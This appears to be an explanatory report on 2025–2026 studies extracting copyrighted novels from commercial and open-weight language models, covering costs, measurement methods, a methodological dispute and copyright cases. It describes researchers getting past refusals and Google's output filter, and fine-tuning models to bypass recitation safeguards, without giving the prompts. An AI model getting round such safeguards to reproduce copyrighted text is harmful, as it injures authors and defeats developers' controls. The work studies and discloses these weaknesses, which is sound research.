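Claude's runs were expensive mainly because the customer has to resend the entire conversation with every request and pay for it again. To write about 118,000 tokens of the first *Harry Potter* novel, Claude 3.7 Sonnet processed 29 million input tokens, roughly 250 for every token it wrote. Anthropic also seemed to add a charge for very long inputs that its public price list did not explain.

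The twelve Claude runs cost about $1,280 in total, but the cost of a run had little to do with how much of the book it reproduced. The most expensive, at $189.20, reproduced 2 percent of *Beloved*. The run on *The Great Gatsby* reproduced almost all of the novel and cost only $39.85, because a short book needs fewer requests and each request includes less earlier text. Gemini 2.5 Pro's runs cost less than a dollar each, except the one on the first *Harry Potter* novel. Grok 3's runs cost between $0.94 and $167.76, and the most expensive reproduced 2.3 percent of *The Hunger Games*.

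These amounts are approximate. Anthropic reported its charges by the day, so the researchers divided them among the runs by token count. OpenAI's billing service was down when they tried to check the GPT-4.1 costs, so they used the price list instead. The $1.37 for *Harry Potter* excludes the discount for repeated input, which would lower it to about $0.83.

The cost of a successful run also excludes the search for settings that worked. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and the first *Harry Potter* novel, that search brought the total to $171.26, seventy times the cost of the run in the table. Buying the book is a better way to read it, and there are easier ways to pirate one, as Cooper and colleagues had already noted about their much cheaper experiments with open-weight models.

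### Why the results do not rank the models

The amount of text the researchers extracted from Gemini 2.5 Pro varied considerably across the nine combinations of settings they tried. The main results use the combination that extracted the most from the first *Harry Potter* novel. For at least one other book, *The Great Gatsby*, a different combination extracted more than the 9.4 percent in the table. Some of the difference between Gemini's *Harry Potter* score and its other scores may therefore come from this choice of settings.

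The study gives no comparable measure of the spread for the other three models. The scores mostly come from the most successful runs, so an average run may have produced less. Errors on xAI's servers also affected Grok 3's results, sometimes ending a run before it reached its request limit.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored high in the table and GPT-4.1 scored low, but Ahmed and colleagues explicitly say these scores do not establish that Claude memorized more of its training data than the other models or that GPT-4.1 was generally harder to extract text from. They also note that the method they used to overcome refusals by Claude and GPT-4.1 might have changed the results for Gemini and Grok. PPC Land nevertheless reads the table as a ranking, describing Claude as the "most susceptible" of the four and crediting GPT-4.1 with the "most robust resistance".

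Cost also kept the study small. The researchers tested only fourteen books, including the negative control.

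## What the test of deployed systems added to research on open-weight models

Cooper and colleagues had extracted nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Llama 3.1 70B before anyone tried it on a commercial model. Their result did not show that a commercial chatbot, with its conversational training and safeguards, would do the same. Ahmed and colleagues showed that the weights of such models still contained long passages of novels and that a paying customer could extract them. Without access to the weights, however, their measurements were much less precise than those possible with open-weight models.

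### One novel in five models

For this novel, Llama 3.1 70B has a coverage of 96.3 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet has an nv-recall of 95.8 percent. The two scores measure different things, so their closeness is a coincidence. In *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?*, a web page about the open-weight study, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues stress that their claims about memorization depend entirely on the procedure they used. Outsiders can't apply that procedure to Claude because they don't have the token probabilities it requires.

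Claude's run is more comparable to the one in which Llama wrote out the whole *Harry Potter* novel, because Llama also continued its own output after a short opening. The researchers inserted headings to help Llama past the ends of chapters, whereas Claude got past them without being given any text from the book. The Atlantic's *AI's Memorization Crisis* (2026) reports that the same technique also extracted more than 10,000 words of Ta-Nehisi Coates's essay "The Case for Reparations" from Llama, about two thirds of the essay, starting from its first sentence.

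For the *Harry Potter* novel, the results support different conclusions about each model:

| Model | What the main result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | The weights encode nearly all of the novel, and anyone who can run the model can regenerate it | What people would see in a product built on the model |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | The weights encode nearly all of the novel, and a customer could extract it after getting past a refusal | How often such a run would succeed |
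| Gemini 2.5 Pro | The weights encode at least three quarters of the novel | Whether the model has memorized the rest |
| Grok 3 | The weights encode about 70 percent or more, and a customer could extract that much without getting past a refusal | Whether the model has memorized the rest |
| GPT-4.1 | The weights encode about 3,200 words of the first chapter | Nearly everything about the later chapters |

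The commercial results also provide new information about training data, which the Llama result did not because Meta's use of Books3 was already documented. Without such documentation, a failed extraction is harder to interpret. For example, Grok 3 may fail to reproduce *Beloved* because xAI never used the novel.

### Why a refusal is not evidence that nothing is memorized

Claude 3.7 Sonnet at first refused to continue *Harry Potter*, but it reproduced nearly all of the novel after the researchers got past the refusal. They used the same February 2025 version throughout, so the novel must already have been in the weights when the model refused.

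A refusal would be evidence against memorization only if models refused less often when they had memorized the book. If a model refuses 90 out of 100 requests for a book it has memorized, and also 90 out of 100 for a book it has never seen, a refusal should not change anyone's estimate of whether it has memorized a book. The real rates are unknown, but models may well refuse more often when they have memorized the book. Developers train models to decline certain kinds of request, and a model may recognize such a request more readily when it concerns a famous novel, which is also the kind it is most likely to have memorized.

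GPT-4.1's answers varied even though the text it had memorized stayed the same. Its main runs ended within the first chapter, but the chapter-by-chapter runs recovered more text, and it sometimes fulfilled a request that it had refused earlier.

A failed extraction is more informative when the model complies with the request. Grok 3 wrote a long continuation of *Beloved* that matched none of the book, which is some evidence that the model has not memorized much of the novel. This evidence is not conclusive, since Llama 3.1 70B also appeared to have memorized little of *Beloved* until the researchers used longer prefixes.

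Nasr and colleagues had already shown with short passages that a chatbot can have memorized text that the standard test doesn't detect. Ahmed and colleagues extended this finding to whole books and more recent models. They were surprised that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, despite their conversational training, continued the books without any attempt to circumvent their safeguards. Such training therefore doesn't reliably prevent long recitation.

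### Where the safeguards acted

Companies had intended to prevent this kind of output. Ahmed and colleagues cite Anthropic's published principles for Claude from 2023 and OpenAI's 2024 rules for its models as examples of policies that cover verbatim copyrighted text. In practice, the four services intervened at different points:

| Model | When asked to continue the opening | Later in the run |
|---|---|---|
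| Grok 3 | Complied | Refused once, partway through *1984* |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied | A filter stopped the text in early trials, and the researchers got around it before the final runs |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Refused until the researchers got past the safeguard | Refused in some early trials but in none of the final runs |
| GPT-4.1 | Refused until the researchers got past the safeguard, often after far more attempts than Claude | Refused in every final run, by the end of the first chapter |

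These observations could not have come from a base model on a researcher's own computer, because such a model has no safeguards. They show that a check at the start of a conversation is not enough. Once Claude was reciting a book, it answered hundreds of further requests for more of the same copyrighted text.

The number of attempts is a poor measure of a safeguard's strength. GPT-4.1 usually required many more attempts than Claude, but the researchers used only one basic instruction and one simple method of getting past refusals. A different instruction might have changed the counts.

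Gemini's filter is the clearest example of a safeguard outside the model. After several exchanges, the API returned an empty response with a link to Google's documentation about reciting copyrighted material. When the response is instead a refusal in ordinary sentences, a customer generally can't tell whether it came from the model's training or from another part of the service.

London Freelance's *Once more, with feeling* quotes researchers who encountered the same filter in a later study. They argue that the filter implies Google also keeps copies of the works outside the model. A filter needs something to compare the output with, but it doesn't have to be complete books. Ippolito and colleagues had built theirs from a compact list of short word sequences.

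ChatGPT's website produced chapters of *The Great Gatsby* that the researchers could not reliably extract through the API, although a website for the general public might be expected to be more tightly guarded. The researchers tried this only informally and with a book in the public domain, so the result is only a reason to test the websites properly. A company can put different instructions and filters around a model in each product, so a test of one product may not hold for another.

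### What an ordinary customer could do

The researchers had no special access to the four companies' models and paid the normal prices, which came to $2.44 for Gemini's run on the *Harry Potter* novel and about $120 for Claude's. Getting past the initial refusals cost little even when it took thousands of attempts. By contrast, repeating the Llama run requires hardware that can hold a model with 70 billion weights, and the skill to control how it generates text.

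The researchers had the same access as an ordinary customer but used it in an unusual way, writing programs that sent hundreds of requests and then comparing the output with a copy of the book. Without that copy, a reader would have had trouble telling which sentences in Claude's loose version of *The Hobbit* were Tolkien's. It would have been much easier to tell which sentences in Claude's version of *1984* were Orwell's.

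The effort required may matter in court. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect judges to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if extracting it is straightforward. (Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, was a co-author of the open-weight study and commented on a draft of the commercial one. He has represented AI companies, including Anthropic and Meta, in copyright suits.)

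### What the researchers had to give up

With an open-weight model, researchers can calculate the probability of an extraction. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 1 30B completes one quotation from *The Great Gatsby* with a probability of 35.2 percent, so extracting it would take fewer than three attempts on average. There is no comparable figure for the copy of *Harry Potter* extracted from Claude. A single successful run rules out only success rates below 5 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Even that weak limit may not apply, because when there were several runs, the study of commercial models mostly reported the one that extracted the most.

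The tests of commercial models also could not map memorization across a whole book. For each character in a book, Cooper and colleagues plot the highest probability of any tested suffix that contains it. The plot shows memorized passages wherever they occur, including isolated ones in the middle of a chapter. A commercial run does not show what the model memorized from the parts of the book that its output never reached.

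The third loss was that the tests of deployed systems can't be repeated exactly, unlike the whole-book run on Llama. The researchers could at least specify dated versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. They had to use undated names for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, so a later customer couldn't tell from the name whether the model had changed.

Finally, the researchers could not compare the commercial models fairly. The open-weight study could compare its models because it used the same passages, probability threshold and method of picking tokens for all 14. Differences between the commercial models' scores reflect a mix of memorization, safeguards, settings and chance, and nobody can separate these effects using the published runs.

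These losses limit what one can say about frequency, about text that did not appear, and about which model memorized the most, but they do not cast doubt on the long matches themselves.

### Books chosen for likely success

Because the researchers chose books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized, their results cannot be used to estimate extraction for books in general, but this selection does not weaken the result for a particular book. Claude reproduced nearly all of *1984*, and the researchers' reason for trying that novel does not affect whether its text was in the model's weights.

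Nor did an optimistic choice guarantee a high score, since most runs still extracted little.

The selection also shows how much the commercial test relied on the open-weight research. Claude's twelve runs cost about $107 each on average, so running Claude once on each of the 200 books from the open-weight study would have cost more than $21,000. The earlier measurements let the researchers make a reasonable guess about which books were worth paying to test.

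This way of choosing books may have both overrepresented heavily memorized books and missed some of them. If a commercial model had memorized a novel that Llama had not, the researchers would probably never have tested that novel.

### Deliberate extraction and ordinary use

OpenAI made the best-known version of the second objection when *The New York Times* accused it of reproducing articles. According to The Atlantic, OpenAI called the newspaper's prompts deceptive and wrote, "Normal people do not use OpenAI's products in this way." The same objection could be made to an experiment in which researchers ask a chatbot for the next passage of a novel several hundred times.

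Ahmed and colleagues accept that they were deliberately looking for memorized books and that this may matter legally. They reply that two of the models continued the books without a jailbreak, and that no technique could have extracted the text if the models had not memorized it. The second reply is stronger, because the researchers later had to get around the filter on Gemini, one of those two models.

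Neither reply shows that people often receive such text in normal use. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) distinguishes between what a model can reproduce when someone tries to extract it and what it tends to reproduce under ordinary prompts. The January study measured the first, so its results could hold even if hardly any customer ever sees a page of *Harry Potter*.

The best figures on ordinary use come from the lawsuits by news organizations. *Explaining regurgitation* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 cases of verbatim reproduction, or 0.00012 percent. The publishers' experts calculated rates in the same range or lower, and the longest passages had 29 and 43 words. OpenAI cited the 24 cases again in a court brief in October 2026, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment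 motion* (2026).

These numbers make it hard to argue that ChatGPT routinely recited the publishers' articles. The experts were not looking for text from novels, so the numbers do not show how often ChatGPT recited those. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* describes earlier research that measured overlap with existing text differently and found far more of it, with up to 15 percent of chatbots' output under ordinary prompts matching text in a snapshot of the web. Much of that overlap has little to do with books, since code was prominent among the longest matches.

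Deliberate testing in the news cases also produced modest results. Rijo reports that the publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts, some of them on models OpenAI had not released. They obtained parts of fewer than 2.6 percent of the works in the suit, and on average less than 4.4 percent of each. A news article usually has fewer copies in circulation than *Harry Potter*, so this fits the pattern in the book studies, in which a determined user can extract a few works at great length but very little of most others.

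### Disclosure and the companies' responses

Ahmed and colleagues found in August 2025 that their procedure worked. On September 9, while the last experiments were under way, they notified Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. They said they would wait 90 days before publishing, which is standard practice for security flaws in software. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the notice. The researchers do not mention an acknowledgement from xAI.

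On November 29, the researchers noticed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat application. Companies regularly retire older models, and the researchers do not link the withdrawal to their notice. When the 90 days ended on December 9, the procedure still worked on some of the systems, but the researchers do not say which ones or how much text they could still extract. They published the study on January 6, 2026.

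A software company can often fix a flaw within 90 days by changing a few lines of code. Removing a novel from a model's weights is much harder, so a company will usually have to improve the safeguards or replace the model. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that perfect safeguards may be impossible and that a company may only be able to make reasonable efforts. Two of the services did not object to the first request, which matters if companies are judged on whether they made reasonable efforts.

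None of the AI companies named in The Atlantic's article, which appeared three days after the study, agreed to an interview. The magazine instead quoted statements that some of them had made before the study. In 2023, OpenAI told the US Copyright Office that "models do not store copies of the information that they learn from", and Google made a similar statement. OpenAI later called the reproduction of news articles a rare bug that it was working to eliminate.

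Several researchers also told The Atlantic that company lawyers had censored or obstructed research on memorization. They would not discuss the cases on the record because they feared retaliation, so readers cannot check the claim. Cooper, who co-wrote the January study, worked until December 2025 for Microsoft, OpenAI's co-defendant in the *New York Times* suit. The paper states that its results should not be attributed to Microsoft.

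### How developers measure memorization themselves

A developer could avoid nearly all the difficulties outside researchers face, because it has the weights, the token probabilities and the training data. It could map any book in that data as Cooper and colleagues did with Llama.

Published reports have often used a simpler measure, the standard prefix-and-suffix test. Ahmed and colleagues cite Google's 2024 report on Gemini 1.5 and Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 as examples. The test can track whether memorization is rising or falling between models, but an average score will not reveal that a model has memorized *1984*.

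A company's results also depend on the stage at which it tests a model, because the standard test misses most of what a finished chatbot has memorized, as it did with ChatGPT. A useful report on books would therefore give results for specific titles, for both the base model and the finished product.

### Newer models

The last objection is that the companies have since replaced the models. This limits the study's practical use, because a result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet can't be used to predict how much text a customer can get from its successors. But the result still shows that Anthropic trained a commercial model on the text of *1984* in some form, and that the model retained nearly all of it.

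A newer model has not necessarily memorized less. xAI gave the same knowledge cutoff, November 2024, for Grok 3 and Grok 4, so their training data may overlap heavily. In Meta's Llama family, the newer models had generally memorized more. Other developers may have made choices that reduced memorization, but only tests of their models could show whether they did.

Stronger safeguards don't show whether a model will reproduce books unless someone has tested them for that purpose. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released about a year after the book experiments, describes additional protection against attempts to bypass the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic reports finding no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Those safeguards are meant to stop people from using the model for cyberattacks, so their strength doesn't show whether it would continue a novel.

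## 2026: later extraction studies and the dispute over what counts as evidence

The coverage figures for open-weight models count only exact matches, and the nv-recall scores for commercial models give no probabilities. In March 2026, Cooper and colleagues published a method for open-weight models that allows small differences from the original text and gives a probability.

In the same month, another group reported that three leading models had reproduced up to 90 percent of some copyrighted books after further training. Cooper disputed that figure in September, arguing that it includes matches far too short to show memorization. Both groups were looking for text that the standard test misses, but they disagree about how far researchers can loosen the test before it counts text the model never memorized.

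### Four ways to measure extraction

Anyone who tests a passage has to decide whether to look at one output or compute a probability, and whether to demand the exact text or accept a near-verbatim version. Cooper and colleagues arrange the four possible tests in a grid:

| | One output | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Is the model's output identical to the original? | How likely is the model to produce the exact original? |
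| Near-verbatim | Is the output within a few changes of the original? | How likely is the model to produce any text within a few changes of the original? |

Discoverable extraction tests whether a model's output exactly matches the training text when the program always takes the most probable token. Ippolito and colleagues had loosened the matching rule to accept near matches, and Hayes and colleagues had replaced the single output with the probability of an exact match. Nobody had a way to combine the two changes and measure the probability of a near match without too much computation.

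A sentence from *The Great Gatsby*, about how Tom and Daisy were careless people, shows what the first three tests miss. The team gave Llama 1 13B the beginning of the sentence and computed the probabilities of several continuations, including these three:

| Continuation | Probability |
|---|---|
| Ends in an ellipsis instead of a full stop | 0.148 |
| Identical to the novel | 0.143 |
| Differs from the novel by two small changes | 0.067 |

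The sentence fails the standard test because the model's first choice is the version with the ellipsis. Ippolito's looser rule would accept that version, but it gives only a yes or no and doesn't show how often the text would appear. Hayes's test gives 14.3 percent but doesn't count the other two versions, which any reader would recognize as the same sentence.

The three continuations have a combined probability of about 36 percent, and there are many more like them. With the new method, the team found near-verbatim continuations with a combined probability of at least 71.6 percent, five times that of the exact text. The model would therefore produce the sentence, exactly or with a few tokens changed, about seven times in ten.

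### Why the fourth test is hard to compute

A program can compute the probability of an exact suffix in one pass, but a near-verbatim test has to cover a huge number of texts. The team allows up to five token insertions, deletions or replacements in a 50-token suffix. Replacing exactly five tokens, with 39 alternatives at each position, already gives about 190 trillion texts. Each would need its own calculation, because changing one token alters the probabilities of all the tokens after it.

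The researchers could instead have the model write many continuations and count the close ones. This works for the *Gatsby* sentence but not for passages near the usual threshold of 0.1 percent, where most batches of a few hundred continuations would contain no match. The team says a reliable estimate can take about 100,000 continuations per passage.

Their solution is a form of beam search, the method Cooper's earlier team had used to regenerate *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. It has four steps:

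1. Start from the prefix and look up the 40 most probable next tokens.
2. Keep the 20 most probable partial continuations. Extend each by its own 40 most probable tokens, which gives 800 candidates, and again keep the best 20.
3. Repeat until the continuations are 50 tokens long. At the last step, keep all of the candidates, up to 800, with their exact probabilities.
4. Discard every candidate that differs from the original by more than five changes, and add up the probabilities of the rest.

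The total is a lower bound because the search may have dropped some near-verbatim continuations. The search takes about as much computation as generating 20 continuations, and repeating it gives the same result.

Keeping only 20 candidates is reasonable because few of the trillions of possible continuations are likely enough to matter. The team proves that a continuation with a probability of at least 0.1 percent can depart from the model's first choice at no more than 9 of the 50 steps, and can use a token from outside the top ten at no more than 2. Beam search concentrates on these continuations. Its outputs tend to be nearly identical, which is a drawback in most applications but useful here.

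A second version of the program checks the distance during the search and drops any continuation that can no longer finish within five changes. This leaves room for better candidates and lets the program stop early if every continuation has been dropped, which saves time on passages the model has not memorized.

### How much more extraction the method finds

The researchers compared the four tests on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2, a family of open models. The largest, with 32 billion weights, gave these extraction rates:

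| | One output | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.61% | 1.42% |
| Near-verbatim | 1.62% | at least 2.57% |

Either change alone more than doubles the rate, and the two together roughly quadruple it. As a negative control, the team ran the tests on 5,000 Wikipedia passages written after the model's training data ended. The rates stayed close to zero, so accepting five changes did not noticeably increase false matches. A match still has to preserve at least 45 of the original 50 tokens in order.

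The effect on a memorized novel was larger. For Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, 1,606 passages passed the threshold only when the team included near-verbatim versions. Of these, 1,289 had zero probability of being reproduced exactly, because at some point the novel's next token was not among the model's 40 candidates. The near-verbatim probabilities of the 1,606 passages were often well above the threshold, averaging 8.6 percent and reaching as high as 86 percent. In one case, the model had a 78 percent chance of producing a version with a space after a dash where the reference copy has none.

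The smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion weights, had only 76 such passages. Exact matching therefore underestimates memorization more in larger models, at least for this novel. The researchers suggest that the larger models may have learned from several editions with different punctuation, but have not tested this. On Wikipedia, the largest OLMo model put slightly more of its probability on the exact text than the smaller ones did, so the pattern doesn't hold for every kind of text.

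The method needs token probabilities, so outsiders who test commercial models still have to rely on output.

### Fine-tuned models and 81 books

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) relied on output from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model from China. (This is a different Liu from the one who led the 2025 experiments with deleted training text.) They fine-tuned the models on a writing task, which got around the safeguards against reciting books. They then prompted the models with summaries of passages from books that were not in the fine-tuning data, and searched the output for the books' own words.

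The test covered 81 books by 47 authors. For 30 of the books, the researchers had fine-tuned the models on other works by the same author. For the remaining 51, they had used only novels by Haruki Murakami, and the test books were by 32 other writers.

The main score is a coverage percentage, which differs from the coverage figures for open-weight models. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged 7.4 percent across the 81 books. The other two models have no baseline because of the cost. After fine-tuning, the three models averaged 35.2 percent for books by the same author and 48.5 percent for books by other authors. Liu and colleagues report a maximum of 85 to 90 percent in their abstract, but their full results include 91.9 percent for GPT-4o on Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*. Some of Gemini's scores are lower because Google's filter blocked the output.

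The longest verbatim passage in a single output was 467 words from *The Hunger Games*, produced by GPT-4o after fine-tuning on Murakami. Before fine-tuning, the model's longest passage from any of the 81 books was 26 words.

The group of books by other authors has many more bestsellers, so its higher average doesn't mean that Murakami's novels were better training material. Across all the books, coverage rose with the number of Goodreads ratings (a rank correlation of 0.70). When the researchers replaced Murakami with randomly chosen authors for five of the test books, the scores changed by only about 3 percentage points on average.

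They also tried two other kinds of fine-tuning data and tested the models on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels worked about as well as Murakami's, but machine-written stories produced much lower scores. Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on real books restores access to text the models had memorized in their original training. This would fit the earlier result in which a fine-tuned GPT-4 reproduced parts of news articles.

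### How the coverage score works

The researchers call their score bmc@5, short for book memorization coverage with a minimum of five words. They compute it in four steps:

1. Divide the book into passages, summarize each one, and collect 100 outputs from the model for each summary.
2. Find every run of at least five consecutive words that an output shares with any part of the book, and mark those words in the book.
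3. Remove the marks from any run of five or more words that also occurs in the summary. Keep what remains of a match only if it still has at least five words.
4. Combine the marks from all the outputs and divide the number of marked words by the length of the book.

The fourth step has a large effect. Suppose ten outputs each contain a different six-word phrase from a 60-word paragraph. If the phrases don't overlap, coverage of the paragraph is 100 percent, although no output has more than six consecutive words of it. The nv-recall score of Ahmed and colleagues would be zero, since it requires passages of at least 100 words in one long text.

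The same merging affects what Liu and colleagues call the longest memorized block. For *The Hunger Games* and GPT-4o, the program assembled a block of 3,761 words from overlapping and adjacent matches in many outputs. This block is about eight times as long as the longest passage in any one output.

Books with similar coverage can therefore have very different evidence behind them. These are some of GPT-4o's results:

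| Book | Coverage before fine-tuning | Coverage after | Longest passage in one output, in words | Passages over 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | 7.9% | 91.9% | 394 | 249 |
| *The Hunger Games* | 9.8% | 79.2% | 467 | 485 |
| *The Handmaid's Tale* | 6.3% | 72.3% | 425 | 551 |
| *Between the World and Me* | 4.8% | 53.8% | 354 | 106 |
| *The Client* | 7.7% | 47.2% | 20 | 0 |
| *The Love Hypothesis* | 5.2% | 43.0% | 17 | 0 |
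| *On Chesil Beach* | 4.5% | 19.6% | 33 | 2 |

John Grisham's *The Client* scores almost as high as Ta-Nehisi Coates's *Between the World and Me*, but GPT-4o reproduced more than a hundred long passages from Coates's book and none from Grisham's.

### Cooper's objections

Cooper wrote the critique after current and prospective plaintiffs asked about using the study as evidence in copyright suits. Cooper mainly criticizes the coverage percentage.

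Five words are about seven tokens, while researchers conventionally require a match of 50. A run like "at the end of the" can turn up in almost any novel, and a model that writes a hundred outputs for every passage has many chances to produce one. Cooper argues that adding up such matches doesn't make them better evidence. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, coverage is between 20 and 51 percent even though no output reproduces more than 20 consecutive words of the passage it was written for. Cooper allows that short matches could in principle add up to valid evidence, but only if a suitable control showed how many to expect without memorization.

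The second objection is that the summaries may leak parts of the text into the prompt. Cooper invents a *Lord of the Rings* example in which the summary mentions Frodo, then his companion Sam, then a decision to go down to the marsh. A model asked to turn this into prose could easily write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh". If the book contains those eight words, they count towards coverage. The third step of the calculation doesn't remove them, because the summary never contains five of them in a row. According to Cooper, the published code also pushed GPT-4o to follow the summary closely, which makes such matches more likely and complicates comparisons with the other two models.

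The two problems reinforce each other because an unusual name makes a five-word match look less like a coincidence, even though the name may have come from the summary.

Cooper's third objection is that the study lacks the right negative control. Cooper argues that the researchers should have run the whole procedure on books published after the models' training data ended, using summaries of those books. Any coverage they found would then have come from chance or from the summaries.

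The experiment with machine-written stories doesn't fill this gap. It changed the fine-tuning data but still tested *The Handmaid's Tale*, which the models had probably seen in training. GPT-4o's coverage of the novel rose from 6.3 to 19.4 percent, while the longest passage it reproduced stayed at 18 words. Liu and colleagues treated this as almost no extraction. Cooper points out that they can't treat 19.4 percent as almost nothing in a control if they count it as nearly a fifth of a book in the main results.

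The experiment also does not show why real novels raise the score so much more. Fine-tuning on literary prose may increase coverage by giving a model better access to memorized text, or by making it better at turning a summary into sentences like those in a novel.

Finally, Cooper rejects the claim that the outputs "could well substitute for the source works". The matching fragments are scattered through other text and may be out of order, so a reader would need the book to find and sort them. The researchers also needed the book to write the summaries. They generated text about 100 times the length of each book, or more than 24,000 books' worth in total. They did not report the cost, but Cooper estimates that GPT-4o alone cost at least $11,500, or about $140 per book.

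### What Cooper accepts

Cooper agrees that a model could not have pieced together the longest passages from a summary, and describes the longest one, at around 460 words, as quite long. The critique is that a few hundred words are far from a whole book, and that a percentage built largely from short matches makes the result look like a whole book.

Another finding by Liu and colleagues supports this view of the long passages. The models often reproduced a different part of the book from the one summarized, and a summary of one scene is unlikely to supply the exact wording of another. The text came from a different part in 40 percent of GPT-4o's passages over 20 words, 21 percent of Gemini's and 14 percent of DeepSeek's.

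### The answer in the revised paper

Liu and colleagues first posted their paper on March 24, 2026, and it has since reached its sixth version. Cooper writes that the paper doesn't report how long the matches are, but the sixth version does, so the critique probably refers to an earlier one. The sixth version also contains three analyses that are missing from the March 31 version, which Liu and colleagues added to answer the kind of objection Cooper raises.

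Liu and colleagues ran two controls for chance matches, pairing each of the 30 books in the same-author group with three unrelated books. Coverage averaged 0.9 percent when they compared the texts of the two books, and 11.1 percent when they compared a book with the outputs the fine-tuned models had written for an unrelated one. The second figure is probably higher in part because the outputs contain about a hundred times as much text. Both are well below the averages of 35.2 and 48.5 percent in the main results, which Liu and colleagues conclude reflect genuine memorization.

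These controls show that coincidence alone can't account for the average scores. But their 11.1 percent is nearly a third of the average for the same-author books, and individual pairs vary around it with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. GPT-4o's 19.6 percent for Ian McEwan's *On Chesil Beach* is less than two standard deviations above the control figure.

The controls also can't detect leakage from the summaries. A summary of an unrelated book doesn't contain the tested book's characters, events or phrases, which Cooper suspects of producing false matches. Cooper asked for a control using a book the models had never seen and summaries of that book.

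One comparison within the new data even lends some support to Cooper's suspicion about literary fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged about 7 percent on the same 30 books when it wrote from summaries of those very books. The fine-tuned models averaged 11.1 percent on them while writing about something else. Memorization of the tested books is an unlikely explanation for most of that increase. It seems more probable that models trained on novels write more ordinary novelistic prose, and that such prose shares more short phrases with any novel. (The comparison is imperfect, because the 7 percent comes from GPT-4o alone and the 11.1 percent from all three models.)

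The second analysis tested whether more revealing summaries led to more extraction. The researchers measured the overlap between each summary and the original passage in four ways, including shared words and shared names, and compared it with the longest match the model produced. Across 73,170 passage-model pairs, the correlations were all close to zero. This is good evidence that the summaries don't explain the long matches, though Cooper had not claimed that they did. The test provides little evidence about matches of five to nine words, because it used only the longest match for each passage.

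In the third analysis, Liu and colleagues break coverage down by match length. For books by authors outside the fine-tuning data, runs of five to nine words make up 76.6 percent of the coverage. Average coverage is 48.5 percent, so only about 11 percent of a typical book would lie in longer runs, and many of those are still far below the conventional 37 words.

### Which claims survive

The evidence still supports the claim that fine-tuning can make these models reproduce long passages from books outside the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning on a different author's work, GPT-4o produced hundreds of passages of more than 20 words from *The Handmaid's Tale*, the longest of them 425 words. Neither chance nor a summary can plausibly explain a match of that length, and the fine-tuning data did not contain the novel, so the text must already have been in the weights.

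The claim that the models reproduced 85 to 90 percent of a book is false in its ordinary meaning, because no output contained close to that much of one. The highest scores probably reflect extensive memorization, since they come with hundreds of long passages, but it is impossible to say whether the memorized share of *Coraline* is 90 percent, 60 percent or something else. For books like *The Client* and *The Love Hypothesis*, the published results don't establish that GPT-4o has memorized any substantial part.

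There is also no good evidence that the outputs could replace the books. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's continuous version of *1984* came much closer to replacing the novel.

Liu and colleagues found that the three models' scores for each book were very similar, with correlations of at least 0.90, and that the models matched largely the same words within each book. They conclude that all three have memorized the same text. That may be true, and Cooper's open-weight study also found models that had memorized the same passages. But the evidence is weaker than it looks. All three models received the same summaries, so leakage from the summaries would also have produced matches in the same places, as would common phrases.

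The other claim is that some of the models trained on complete pirated copies. The researchers looked for the 50 longest passages from each book in two large collections of web text. About 13 percent of the passages over 150 words were in neither, even ignoring differences in punctuation and capital letters. The researchers also found 80 of the 81 books in Books3 or LibGen. They acknowledge that this evidence is circumstantial, because the two web collections don't include the whole web. Most of the very long passages were available online, where a model could have learned them without a pirated copy.

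The main uncertainty would be fairly cheap to reduce. Cooper estimates that running one recent book through the fine-tuned GPT-4o would cost less than $200, and that repeating the fine-tuning would cost about $300 more. If the model scored 15 percent on a novel it could not have seen, most of the published averages would need only a modest correction, but at 40 percent they would mean very little.

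## 2025 to 2026: extraction results in copyright cases

Lemley and Cooper count more than a hundred pending lawsuits that accuse AI developers of infringing copyright. Most are about copying works to train a model. Developers generally admit to that copying and argue that it was lawful, so plaintiffs don't need extraction to prove it. Extraction matters more for deciding whether a model's output infringes a copyright and whether the model itself is a copy of the works it has memorized.

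### Outputs, models and fair use

An output can infringe a copyright without repeating an author's exact words if it takes enough of the author's expression. In 2025 Judge Sidney Stein, who oversees the copyright cases against OpenAI in New York, refused to dismiss authors' claims that some ChatGPT outputs, including a detailed summary of *A Game of Thrones*, were too similar to their books. A California judge had earlier rejected the much broader theory that everything a model writes infringes the books in its training data.

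Whether the model itself is a copy has larger consequences. If Llama 3.1 70B is a copy of *1984*, everyone who downloads the model receives a copy of the novel, whatever they plan to use the model for. US courts can also order the destruction of infringing copies. Some early plaintiffs argued that a model is an unlawful adaptation of everything it was trained on, and judges generally disagreed. According to Lemley and Cooper, US courts have not yet faced the narrower question of whether a model is a copy of a particular work it has memorized.

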